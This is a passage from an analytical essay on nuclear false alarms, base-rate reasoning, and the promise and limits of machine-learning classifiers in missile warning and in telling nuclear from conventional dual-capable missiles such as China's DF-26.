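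A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm of 3 June 1980. To test its lines, NORAD continually sent the other command posts messages formatted like real attack reports, with zeros in place of missile counts. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles and then 200, and in less than two minutes bomber crews were ordered to start their engines. NORAD's own screens showed nothing wrong because they received the data by another route, and NORAD could not see what it was sending to others.

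Officers soon concluded that the data were false. The sensors showed no launches, the numbers followed no pattern matching a real attack, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. The alert still lasted half an hour, and Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. Three days later NORAD recreated the conditions to find the fault, and bomber crews started their engines again. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He was also determined that repeated false alarms not lead anyone to ignore a real one.

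NORAD changed the message format and installed a display of its outgoing messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feed, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. Software testing moved to a separate site, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had recognised the machine's errors and prevented any irrevocable step. They also asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began during such confusion. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, is more sceptical of official confidence. He points out that a false alert during a real Soviet missile test or a political crisis might have led officers to launch the bombers or do something worse.

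### What Petrov saw

The Soviet Union had radars around its borders that could give its leaders as much as 15 minutes' warning. To gain about 15 more, it built a satellite system called Oko ("Eye"), which was new in 1983. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) compares Oko with the American system. Oko satellites looked sideways at the American missile fields from high above northern Europe. A rising missile would stand out against black space, and sunlight reflected from clouds would have to pass through a long stretch of air that absorbs infrared. American satellites looked down at the whole face of the Earth, where sunlit clouds and snow can be mistaken for a missile's flame.

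Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Moscow time, the satellite on watch was near the top of its orbit, about 32,000 kilometres up. It was in line with the sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, a major missile field. Forden and colleagues think there were scattered clouds high above the base. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but at this angle they could have acted as mirrors and sent a concentrated beam to the satellite, with little air above them to absorb it. Designers had chosen the viewing angle to suppress reflected sunlight, but in this case it would have greatly increased it. The three call this explanation of the false alarm a "guess", but the Soviet response supports it. The following year Moscow apparently began keeping a satellite in a different orbit that viewed the same fields from another angle.

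The software reported one launch and then four more, probably as other clouds caught the light. The London research institute Chatham House says that the console gave the warning its highest reliability rating and that readings from other Oko satellites matched. The matching readings are hard to reconcile with Forden and colleagues' account, in which the satellites took turns and the reflection depended on the exact position of one of them.

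Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command that night at Serpukhov-15, the control centre south of Moscow. His job was to assess the warning and report to his supervisors, who would inform the General Staff, who would consult the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. He reported a false alarm, and in later interviews he gave several reasons. He thought an American attack would involve a massive salvo, not five missiles from a single base. He knew that the system was new and had flaws, and he had spent weeks helping to debug its main computer. The high reliability grade made him more suspicious, because he did not think the system could be that certain in the conditions that night. He also had a gut feeling, and he later put the odds that the attack was real at "50/50".

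Later accounts, including Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm*, add that the ground radars showed nothing unusual. This could have given Petrov little evidence when he decided, because the radars could not have detected missiles from Montana until about halfway through their flight. According to a note printed with Forden and colleagues' article in *Peace Magazine*, he made his judgement less than five minutes after the alarm began, when the radars would have shown nothing even in a real attack.

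Petrov's best argument was about how Americans would start a war. It was sound, but it worked only because the false alarm showed so few launches. Forden points out that if the sunlight had produced hundreds of reported launches, the Soviet Union might have fired its missiles. The simulated attack on NORAD's screens in 1979 was massive, so Petrov's argument would not have helped there.

How close this came to war is uncertain. The alarm may have gone to the General Staff automatically, whatever Petrov did. Andropov feared an American first strike and in 1981 had ordered his intelligence services to look for signs of one, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks before the alarm. However, Chatham House reports that the Soviet Union was probably prepared to launch under attack but not on the first warning. If so, commanders would have waited for the radars, which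 would have shown no missiles. Petrov at least spared them a dangerous quarter of an hour, when the main protection against a launch would have been their willingness to wait.

### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar operators like a missile from an American Trident submarine that might explode high in the atmosphere and blind their radars before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the operators. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had, for the first time, activated his "nuclear football", the case that connected him to his senior military advisers.

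Forden writes that Russia was briefly ready for a full-scale nuclear attack on the United States. He also thinks Yeltsin's display must have shown no massive attack, because Russian satellites were still watching the American missile fields around the clock. The radars correctly detected a rocket rising near Russia but could not show its purpose, and the absence of other launches probably settled the question.

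### How likely is an alarm to be real?

Petrov had to judge from a few facts whether an alarm was more likely to be true or false. As with the launchers leaving their garrison, the answer depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If *p* is the chance of an attack on a given day and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without one, the chance that an alarm is real is

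0.99 × *p* ÷ (0.99 × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

A crisis makes an attack more likely, but it also brings unusual activity, with more missile tests and more aircraft in the air. The last row of the table shows the result if this activity makes false alarms ten times as frequent.

| Situation | Chance of attack per day | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet times | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 day in 10,000 | about 1% |
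| Crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 day in 10,000 | about 91% |
| Crisis with unusual activity | 1 in 1,000 | 1 day in 1,000 | about 50% |

The numbers are illustrative and favor the detector. One false alarm in 10,000 days is one in 27 years, but American officers convened four threat assessment conferences between January 1979 and October 1980, about one every five months. At that rate, even the crisis alarm would be only about 14 per cent likely to be real.

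Officers do something like this calculation informally. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, low tension with Moscow in November 1979 made officers sceptical of the alarm from the beginning. In a crisis, the same reasoning would make them readier to believe a false alarm.

A second sensor can make it much easier to tell whether an alarm is real. Suppose a radar confirms 99 of every 100 real attacks and wrongly confirms one of every 100 false alarms. If the radar detects nothing once the missiles should be in view, the chance that the crisis alarm is real falls from 91 to about 9 per cent. In quiet times, a confirmation raises the chance from 1 to about 50 per cent. Both results assume that the radar's errors are independent of the satellite's.

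Nobody knows the true base rate, because no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack. The United States and Russia have had intercontinental missiles since about 1960, or for roughly 24,000 days. If the risk had been the same every day, the absence of an attack would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only daily chances above about one in 8,000. The historical record is therefore consistent with a daily chance of one in 8,000, at which the detector's alarm would be slightly more likely than not to be real, and with one in a million, at which it would almost certainly be false. In reality the risk varied. It was clearly higher in October 1962 than in an ordinary month, but no method can measure how much higher. The risk also depends on the rival's decisions, which may depend on whether it sees bombers starting their engines.

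### New software for an old problem

Missile warning systems have long compared signals with known examples. Hart and Goldwater describe a system that compared satellite readings with the infrared signatures of earlier Soviet missiles. Developers now want to use machine learning to improve these comparisons and include more kinds of data. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, reviews the American projects. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it was likely to be a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that human analysts might miss. Researchers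 have also proposed software that monitors the sensors for malfunctions.

There is a good case that such tools would make war less likely. Software can catch the kinds of mistakes that occurred from 1979 to 1983. A program that tracks orbiting debris could have recognised the falling rocket body. A program that compared NORAD's outgoing messages with its sensor data could have stopped the chip's random twos before any crew started an engine, and NORAD's repairs after June 1980 included automatic checks of this sort. The sun angle that triggered Oko's false alarm was predictable from the satellite's orbit, and later hardware and software changes filtered out such reflections. If better filtering cut false alarms to a tenth, the probability that the crisis alarm with unusual activity was real would rise from 50 back to 91 per cent, and a frightened government would have far fewer alarms to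 misread.

Software could also give people more time. In November 1979, officers needed a minute to notice the anomalies and several more to be officially sure. A program could make the same comparison almost instantly, leaving officers those minutes to consider what sensor data cannot show, such as whether an attack makes political sense. Software would also run on every shift, whereas Petrov was on duty that night only because a colleague was ill, and a different officer might have followed the procedure.

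The case for using AI in missile warning is strongest for mistakes that engineers already know how to recognize. Satellites have recorded many missile tests, space launches and battlefield missiles, including every Scud that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. They have never recorded a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to use simulations to train a system to recognize one. The false attack warning of November 1979 came from a simulation, so a classifier trained on similar data might have given it a very high score. Officers recognized the error because the satellites and radars showed no attack, and a classifier could use that evidence only if it received their data separately. Engineers can adjust a classifier's scores for a new base rate, but nobody can supply the base rate for a nuclear attack.

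Software that discards false tracks can also discard a true one. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the satellites had to be sensitive enough to miss no launch without flooding the system with irrelevant signals, and called the balance a continuing problem. In 1980 officers reviewed doubtful cases themselves, and had reviewed 147 in 18 months. If a filter removes most of these cases, the officers gain time but lose practice, and they are less likely to notice when the filter is wrong. Petrov doubted the computer partly because he had seen it fail. An officer whose system hides its failures would have less reason to doubt it. According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), a false positive could be devastating because it is difficult to explain how neural networks reach their conclusions.

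Dual phenomenology works because infrared sensors and radars seldom make the same mistake, but if one model interprets both, a flaw in the model can cause the same error in both readings. If the flaw made the radar reading repeat the satellite's mistake half the time, half of all false alarms would be confirmed, instead of one in 100. In quiet times a confirmed alarm would be about 2 per cent likely to be real, but a crew that still believed the two sensors were independent would think it was about 50 per cent. In June 1980 officers became suspicious partly because the command posts received different numbers, and a single fused picture would remove that clue. Hart and Goldwater recommended that the people who judge whether an attack is under way should remain separate from those who would respond to it, but this would achieve little if both groups relied on the same model's summary. Designers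 can avoid much of this by running a separate model on each sensor and keeping the raw data on screen, though this would make the system slower and more complex.

Commanders would decide whether to use the saved minutes for more careful thought, and there is some reason to doubt that they would. Satellites roughly doubled the warning of a land-based missile attack in the 1970s, and by the end of the decade launch under attack was part of American planning. The satellites may not have caused the change, but a government can hardly plan to launch before impact without enough warning. If AI saves five minutes, planners might let the president use them to check again. They might also give the president more strike options to consider, or plan on an assessment that takes five minutes less. A rival that expects faster American decisions may then speed up its own. The pressure to decide quickly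 would be greatest if a conventional war had damaged some of the warning satellites, because the model would have less data when leaders most wanted an answer.

Governments often answer such worries by promising to keep a human in the loop. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that people who say this presumably have someone like Petrov in mind, and that the Chinese ship episode shows the limits of the idea. Lin (2025), in slides for a conference of Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, asks what the loop includes. Many governments have promised in some form that a person will decide whether to launch. It is less clear whether the promise covers assessing early warning data, and Lin asks what it would mean if the president's information came only from screens driven by GPT.

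Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, took the argument further with the psychologist Paul Slovic in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 2026. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that present AI could lead to nuclear war even if people formally make every decision, because it can give false, misleading or too much information to people who already judge such matters badly. The paper emphasises psychic numbing, the failure of feeling to keep up with the number of victims. In its survey experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city would end sooner, with no more American troops killed. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 per cent supported it, and when it would kill two million, 27.6 per cent of a separate group did.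 When respondents then saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent, because the smaller strike now looked moderate.

The experiment is limited evidence about warning systems because its respondents were members of the public, not presidents or generals, and they faced neither an incoming attack nor a false report. It also involved no AI, so it did not test the claim that AI makes numbing more dangerous. It does support the narrower point that accurate information cannot by itself make people give deaths their proper weight. That weight affects how certain a leader needs to be before launching. If launching on a false alarm is 100 times worse than failing to launch during a real attack, a leader should launch only if the alarm is more than 99 per cent likely to be real, and the crisis alarm, at 91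 per cent, does not meet that threshold. If numbing makes the wrongful launch feel only nine times worse, the threshold drops to 90 per cent and the same alarm meets it.

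## Missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads

Several countries field missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and anyone watching one on the road or in flight may be unable to tell which it carries. Better filters might remove most false launches from a missile warning system, but they could not identify the warhead on a real missile. A classifier's ability to distinguish the two kinds of weapon depends more on whether they differ in ways a sensor can detect than on the classifier's design.

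### China's DF-26

The DF-26 is a Chinese ballistic missile that is launched from a lorry and can fly about 4,000 kilometres, far enough to hit American bases on Guam. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 300 launchers in eight brigades and may be forming two more brigades. The Pentagon counted 18 launchers in 2018 and now estimates that China has 300, along with 550 missiles. Most of the missiles probably carry conventional warheads, because the paper estimates that China has assigned perhaps 100 nuclear warheads to the whole force.

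*Is It a Nuke?* (Acton, 2020) cites a feature of China's DF-26 missile known as "change the warhead, not the missile". Some analysts believe crews can swap the warhead on any DF-26, possibly even after loading the missile onto its lorry. Kristensen and colleagues are more doubtful, since a nuclear mission needs special hardware, software and people. The Pentagon lists three variants, and in September 2025 China paraded a conventional one, the DF-26D, which may be a fourth. It is unclear from public sources whether the variants look different from outside.

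In peacetime, China keeps most of its nuclear warheads away from its missiles, in a central complex in the Qinling mountains and in smaller regional stores. A special unit at each regional missile base looks after the warheads and moves them. For mobile brigades, the base rather than the brigade probably oversees fitting the warheads to missiles. Analysts disagree about whether this would happen in the field or underground before the launchers left. If it happens underground, satellites won't see a DF-26 being fitted with a nuclear warhead.

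For a long time a launcher's garrison was a good clue to whether its warhead was nuclear or conventional, because China put the two kinds of missile in separate brigades. Acton warned that the DF-26 might end this practice, since a brigade that could do both jobs would be cheaper and more flexible. The 646 Brigade at Korla in Xinjiang reportedly now does both. In the list of brigades that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) published, the other brigades that probably have the DF-26 also have a nuclear role, although there are too few warheads to arm most of their launchers. The list has question marks throughout, and according to a note, one of these brigades may have an anti-ship version instead.

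The nuclear and conventional roles of these missiles may also be growing more alike. According to the Pentagon's December 2025 report, as quoted by The Washington Times (2025), the DF-26 would be "well suited for delivering a low-yield nuclear weapon". Large nuclear warheads and precise conventional ones suit different targets, so the target offers some clue to the warhead. A small, precise nuclear warhead might be aimed at the same runway as a conventional one, which would make the target a weaker clue.

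Russia's Iskander-M is a short-range ballistic missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Acton found that Russia separates few, if any, of its dual-capable missiles into nuclear and conventional units, so an observer who identifies an Iskander unit can tell almost nothing about its warheads. Russia bases dual-capable missiles in Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, where it has renovated a site with partly buried bunkers and triple fencing that looks suitable for nuclear warheads. The renovation does not show whether any warheads are there, and Russia may only want to be able to bring them in quickly. Russia has fired many conventional Iskanders at Ukraine since 2022, so anyone watching a launch today has good reason to expect a conventional warhead, even though nothing visible on the missile indicates one.

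### Before launch and after

Most of the debate about these weapons has focused on the minutes after launch, when a government might mistake an incoming conventional missile for a nuclear one and retaliate before it landed. Acton argues that the longer period before launch is probably more dangerous. He calls mistaking a conventional weapon for a nuclear one a false positive, and the reverse a false negative. The consequences depend on when the mistake occurs.

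| When | False positive | False negative | Who could make the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Overrating the rival's readiness to use nuclear weapons, or underrating its conventional forces | Missing a nuclear threat, or underrating the danger of attacking | Any nuclear-armed state that can watch its rival's aircraft or launchers |
| After launch | Believing that a nuclear attack is under way and retaliating before impact | Little extra danger, because the nuclear explosion itself will drive what follows | The United States and Russia, and perhaps soon China |

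After launch, a leader has a few minutes and can essentially only wait or fire. Before launch, the ambiguity can last for weeks, and the leader can raise an alert, issue a threat, move submarines or bomb the launchers. Acton thinks leaders are more likely to act when they have these lesser options. The danger before launch also extends to more countries. North Korea cannot fire before incoming warheads land, but its air-defence radars can detect American bombers. In 2017 it called a flight of B-1B bombers a "nuclear bomb dropping drill", although the B-1B had lost its nuclear mission in 1994.

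China may be joining the states that could retaliate before an incoming missile lands. The Pentagon believes that China had five early-warning satellites by early 2025 and is moving towards launching on warning. Kristensen and colleagues reply that the same preparations could help China disperse its forces quickly in a crisis, and they see little evidence that it has abandoned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. China is also developing more conventional uses for its long-range missiles. The Straits Times' *China develops missile to target planes thousands of kilometres away* (2026) describes a glide vehicle that would carry air-to-air missiles towards distant aircraft, and raises the possibility that a rival would mistake its launch for a nuclear one.

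### What follows from a wrong label

A strike on the wrong launchers is the most direct route to escalation. In a war over Taiwan, American commanders would want to destroy the DF-26s that threatened Guam. If their software labelled a group of launchers conventional when several carried nuclear warheads, and aircraft destroyed the group, Beijing would see an attack on its nuclear forces and would not know about the labelling error. Acton accepts that a few such strikes could not remove China's ability to retaliate, but he fears that Chinese leaders would take them for the start of a larger campaign and respond by making nuclear threats, fitting more warheads to missiles or, in the worst case, using nuclear weapons on a limited scale. Washington, believing it had carried out an ordinary conventional raid, would see any of these responses as extreme.

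American analysts made a mistake of this kind in 1962. The Soviet Union sent Cuba two types of coastal cruise missile with nearly identical airframes, one conventional and one nuclear, along with about 80 nuclear warheads for the second type. Analysts correctly identified the conventional missiles at four sites. The nuclear ones were still in crates, and analysts assumed that they were also conventional. Better photographs of the four sites would have made the analysts more confident without correcting their mistake. The American military then planned an invasion of Cuba without knowing that the defenders had nuclear cruise missiles.

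A false negative can also hide a threat that a government wants its rival to notice. In the Berlin crisis of 1958–59, the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles in East Germany as a signal, and President Eisenhower probably never learned of it. If a government deploys dual-capable missiles as a nuclear warning and its rival's software classifies them as conventional, the government would believe that the rival had seen the warning and ignored it, and might escalate further.

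Acton's main example of the opposite error, a false positive, began with a report about a ship's cargo, as the near-boarding of 2026 did. In October 1973, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, American intelligence detected radiation that seemed to come from a Soviet freighter bound for Egypt. The report helped to prompt a worldwide American nuclear alert on 24 October. Two days later the CIA told President Nixon that the ship was "probably" carrying nuclear warheads. By 30 October it called this only a possibility, and later tests showed that the detector often registered radiation that was not there. Moscow may have answered the alert with a preliminary order to part of its missile force. Because the alert was also meant to warn Moscow not to send troops, nobody can say how much the faulty detector contributed.

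Leaders also tend to make assumptions when information is missing. During the Cuban crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that if the missiles on the island had nuclear warheads, planners must assume that the aircraft did too. There was almost no evidence that the MiG-21 fighters did, and President Kennedy thought, correctly, that they probably carried ordinary bombs. Similarly, the Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) finds that uncertainty about China's growing forces has led some American officials to make worst-case assumptions that are possible but not necessarily the most likely.

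Acton thinks that leaders who know they are uncertain are less dangerous than leaders who are wrong, because their uncertainty accurately reflects what they know and may make them careful. A classifier that has to choose between "nuclear" and "conventional" can therefore do harm by replacing uncertainty with a mistake. A classifier that reports its uncertainty as a probability may also do harm. Psychologists have found, though not in every experiment, that people prefer gambles with known odds to gambles with unknown odds. Acton suggests that American leaders might be slower to attack missiles that analysts could not characterise at all than missiles with an estimated chance of being conventional. If so, displaying "77 per cent conventional" could make leaders more willing to order a strike even if analysts had learned little about the missiles.

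### Warning and command systems with two jobs

The entanglement of nuclear and conventional forces goes beyond missiles. Satellites, radars and communications networks that warn of nuclear attack or carry nuclear orders often support conventional fighting as well. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) describes three ways attacks on such systems could lead to nuclear use during a conventional war.

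**Crisis instability** is pressure to use nuclear weapons early for fear of losing them. For example, American aircraft might bomb a Chinese command post because it directs conventional missiles against Guam. If the post also relays orders to nuclear brigades, Chinese leaders may lose contact with some of those brigades, conclude that an attack on the rest is coming, and consider launching nuclear missiles while they still can.

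Misinterpreted warning can arise even when the attacked country's nuclear weapons are safe. China might destroy American early-warning satellites because they help American defences intercept conventional missiles. A country preparing a nuclear strike would also want to disable those satellites, so Washington might think the attack was preparation for a nuclear strike and put its bombers on alert or threaten nuclear retaliation. Chinese leaders who had not planned one would then see an American nuclear threat in a war they thought was conventional.

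The **damage-limitation window** is the time a country has left to reduce the harm of a nuclear war before it loses the means to do so. The United States openly plans to limit that harm by destroying some enemy weapons before launch and intercepting others, which requires satellites and communications. If China began attacking these systems, advisers might tell the president that such an operation would become impossible within days. A president who thought nuclear war was likely anyway might feel pressed to act before then. Acton later added a preface to make clear that he does not believe the operation would work. He argues that leaders may be reluctant to give up an option they wrongly think is useful.

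In all three cases, somebody has to work out the purpose of an attack on a satellite or command post. The physical event is the same whether the attacker is preparing a nuclear strike or trying to win an air battle. The purpose of an intrusion into a nuclear command network is unclear in the same way. Software may quickly identify which satellite has failed and which weapon hit it. That is useful, but it doesn't establish the attacker's purpose, which is the dangerous uncertainty.

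### Why a classifier may not help

An ordinary image classifier should be able to tell China's nuclear DF-21A from its conventional DF-21D in a clear satellite picture. The DF-21A has a flat-topped canister on a tractor-trailer, while the DF-21D has a canister with a long nose on a single rigid chassis. The classifier would have far fewer visible differences to use when the nuclear and conventional versions share a missile and a lorry, as at least some DF-26s apparently do.

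Suppose that a DF-26 launcher leaves its garrison. If China has 550 of the missiles and 100 warheads for them, just under one in five could be nuclear, so 20 per cent is a reasonable starting estimate. Now suppose that a classifier detects some small visual sign, such as a way of parking, that occurs in 60 per cent of nuclear units and 50 per cent of conventional ones. The sign is 1.2 times as common among nuclear units. To update the estimate, an analyst turns it into odds and multiplies by that ratio:

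0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25, then 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30, then 0.30 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 23%.

If the sign is absent, the estimate falls to about 17 per cent, which calls for much the same decision as 23 per cent. The starting estimate matters more than the classifier. If China sent its nuclear missiles out first, one to each of 100 out of 300 launchers, the starting estimate would be 33 per cent and the sign would raise it to about 38.

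A larger network and more pictures would not change this. They would give a more exact estimate of the ratio of 1.2, but the two kinds of unit would still overlap, which limits how well any classifier can do with that evidence. Accuracy is a poor measure in such a case, because a program that labelled every launcher conventional would be right 80 per cent of the time and would miss every nuclear weapon.

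A classifier would also be hard to train. Acton writes that China, Russia and the United States appear never to load nuclear warheads onto dual-capable systems in peacetime, so engineers probably have no ordinary photographs of a nuclear-armed DF-26 on the road to label. Exercises with dummy warheads may not resemble the real thing. The labels can also change. In 2020 Acton listed the DF-17, a Chinese hypersonic missile, as possibly dual-capable, following reports of American intelligence assessments. The Pentagon's 2022 report still described it as possibly able to carry nuclear warheads, but later editions describe it only as conventional, and Kristensen and colleagues leave it out of their count of nuclear forces.

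### Guards, convoys and radio traffic

AI could contribute more by monitoring how warheads are handled than by examining the missile. Nuclear warheads need guards, special vehicles, secure storage and reliable communications. If a DF-26 met a vehicle that transports nuclear warheads, Acton thinks there would be strong grounds for calling the missile nuclear. Software can watch many storage sites at once, compare convoys with earlier ones, and combine radio traffic with images. It can also add up weak clues. Twenty independent clues, each as weak as the one above and all pointing the same way, would raise the estimate from 20 per cent to about 90. But such clues are seldom independent, because one convoy brings guards, vehicles and radios together.

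Suppose a classifier can detect a full nuclear escort, and finds one with 90 per cent of nuclear units and 9 per cent of conventional ones. A launcher with an escort is then about 71 per cent likely to be nuclear, and a launcher without one is less than 3 per cent likely. This improvement could stop a commander from attacking the most dangerous targets, but a campaign hits many launchers. If each launcher's warhead type were independent of the others', a strike on 20 launchers without escorts would have about a 42 per cent chance of destroying at least one nuclear missile. In practice, launchers from one battalion probably carry the same kind of warhead, which would make such a mistake less likely but increase the number of nuclear missiles lost in each one.

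The rival can also change the evidence. A leaked Chinese military textbook from 2004 recommends camouflage, movement at night and under cloud, and feints by small forces. If China concealed the escorts of half its nuclear units, a launcher without a visible escort would be about 13 per cent likely to be nuclear, and the same strike on 20 launchers would almost certainly hit at least one nuclear launcher. If China instead gave escorts to a third of its conventional units, a launcher with an escort would be only 40 per cent likely to be nuclear. In either case, the software would recognise every vehicle correctly and still give a worse answer, unless its operators knew that Chinese practice had changed.

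Continuous tracking would avoid some of this, because an analyst who followed each launcher from the moment a crew loaded it would not have to judge by appearances. Acton calls this the most reliable method, but a daunting one. Software that lost each launcher once every hundred hours on average would lose about half of them within three days. It might also fail to identify a launcher when it found one again. Losses would be more frequent in an intense war, because China would probably attack the American satellites and aircraft tracking the launchers.

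### The catch

Software that could distinguish nuclear launchers from conventional ones could also be used to target them. The United States might want to track every DF-26 to avoid hitting the nuclear ones, but it could use the same location data to destroy them, and China could not tell which it intended. Acton notes that this concern may lead Beijing and Moscow to refuse to explain how their nuclear and conventional units differ, even if they did not adopt dual-capable missiles to protect their nuclear forces.

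China's confidence that it could retaliate rests largely on hiding its launchers. Kristensen and colleagues argue that no adversary could destroy them all because they are in tunnels across vast mountain areas. Better tracking would weaken that confidence. China could respond by dispersing its launchers earlier in a crisis, fitting warheads sooner, sending out more decoys, or planning to fire on warning. Several of these steps would make the launchers harder to classify, and all of them would look threatening to Washington. Johnson's argument implies that China might take them even if the tracking software worked badly.

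The danger depends on which forces the software can find. DF-26s cannot reach the continental United States. Kristensen and colleagues count 475 launchers for Chinese missiles that can, and they estimate that over 300 of these may have missiles. A Chinese leader who lost some DF-26s in 2026 would still have a much larger force to retaliate with than China had a decade earlier. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that a bigger arsenal could make Beijing less likely to overreact. Tracking only regional missiles would therefore be less alarming than also tracking the long-range mobile ones, but a government under attack might not know which missiles were being tracked.

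### The case that these weapons are not especially dangerous

Matthew Kroenig and Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council think the worry about dual-capable weapons is exaggerated. *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (2021) begins with the historical record. The bomber that dropped the first atomic bomb was also a conventional bomber, and the United States flew the same type over Korea while its leaders were making nuclear threats. American bombers with cameras flew into Soviet airspace, and Soviet fighters shot some down. India used Mirage 2000 jets, which can carry nuclear bombs, against Pakistani forces in 1999 and to bomb a target inside Pakistan in 2019. Nobody used nuclear weapons during the Korean War, the Soviet overflights or the Indian strikes.

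They also dispute the "use it or lose it" logic behind crisis instability. They argue that a leader who fears losing the arsenal has other choices, including diplomacy, conventional retaliation, hiding the remaining forces, and surrender. Firing first at the United States would be the worst choice, because American submarines would survive and could answer with far greater force. A limited strike of one or two weapons would not help either, because it frightens an opponent only if more can follow, and a state that is losing its arsenal cannot convincingly threaten more. They see no reason why a secure ability to retaliate, if it deters nuclear attack in peacetime, should stop doing so after a few launchers are hit.

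Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons regularly fly near Alaska, and nobody advises an American president to answer with a nuclear strike. Kroenig and Massa ask why a leader in Beijing or Pyongyang would be more reckless. Leaders would often have too little time to launch before an attack arrived anyway. A bomber flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour and detected 100 kilometres away would arrive in six minutes, before most governments could confirm the threat, decide and launch.

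Kroenig and Massa add that ambiguity may keep the peace. Hundreds of DF-26s give an attacker far more targets to destroy, so a disarming strike is less tempting. An attacker who cannot tell which missiles are nuclear may also avoid attacking any of them. Acton reports a similar view from two Chinese scholars, Li Bin and Tong Zhao, who say that Beijing did not set out to mix its nuclear and conventional forces but is finding the mixture potentially useful. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that ambiguity deters an attacker only if the attacker thinks escalation is a real risk, yet they advise Washington that it can target such systems without undue fear.

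Caitlin Talmadge, a political scientist, reached a different conclusion in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017). As Kroenig and Massa quote her, Chinese leaders under heavy conventional attack "could reasonably come to believe" that the United States was trying to destroy their nuclear forces, and might see limited nuclear use as the "least bad option". She did not think a full-scale Chinese nuclear attack was likely. Her argument depends on how a leader's view of the enemy's aims changes during a war, as command posts and launchers are destroyed and reassurances become harder to believe. Kroenig and Massa compare nuclear use with the options a calm outsider would list, whereas Talmadge considers which of those options would still seem available to leaders who thought the enemy intended to destroy them.

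Some evidence about China fits her account. Kristensen and colleagues report that Chinese officials have said privately in the past that China might use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked its nuclear forces with conventional ones. The Pentagon believes that Beijing would probably consider nuclear first use if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's survival. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that a leader with nothing left to lose might use nuclear weapons, but they treat this as a separate problem. It is hard to see how anyone could separate the two problems in a war that had gone that badly.

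Acton's argument holds up against much of Kroenig and Massa's criticism because most of that criticism concerns a direct jump from a damaged launcher to a nuclear attack, which he considers the extreme case. He thinks the likelier danger is a spiral in which each side disperses forces, raises alerts and issues threats in response to the other. Kroenig and Massa list several of these steps among the sensible alternatives to nuclear use: sending submarines to sea, putting nuclear-armed bombers on alert, moving mobile missiles, and raising the risk of war to make the other side back down. Each step may be sensible for the state that takes it, but an opponent that has mislabelled the launchers will see a nuclear alert with no apparent cause, and a classifier may then treat the alert as further evidence that the first label was right.

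### What could settle it

The historical record is reassuring but limited. Suppose that in 20 past crises a state used dual-capable weapons against a nuclear-armed rival or attacked the rival's own, and that none led to nuclear use. If the risk were the same each time, it could still be as high as about 14 per cent per crisis, at 95 per cent confidence. Kroenig and Massa concede that there has never been a large war between nuclear powers, or a case in which dual-capable weapons were plausibly in a position to disarm a nuclear power.

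The war in Ukraine has provided evidence that neither side of the debate had in 2021. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and in June 2025 they destroyed or damaged bombers that Russia uses for both nuclear and conventional missions. Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response. This supports Kroenig and Massa, especially against the simplest version of the "use it or lose it" argument. It is weaker evidence about a war between China and the United States, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Moscow had little reason to think that a disarming attack was about to follow.

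Some of the disagreement could be tested without a war. An air force could hide dummy warheads among its own launchers and ask analysts, with and without AI, to find them while a separate team tried to deceive both groups. This would show how often labels were wrong and whether the software's confidence fell when the deception began. Satellite pictures of Chinese exercises could show whether nuclear and conventional DF-26 units disperse together, which would make a false positive more likely. Leaders' reactions are harder to observe. Russian records from the days after the Armavir strike would show whether any officer saw the loss of the radar as preparation for a nuclear attack, and how the others responded, but those records will probably stay secret for decades.

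## How classifiers perform on data unlike their training data

Hiding dummy warheads among real launchers would test whether software's confidence scores fall once an opponent starts to deceive it. Civilian researchers run similar experiments, in which they train a classifier under one set of conditions, test it under another, and measure how often it is right and how well its confidence scores predict whether it is right. The results depend heavily on how the two sets of conditions differ.

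### Three kinds of shift

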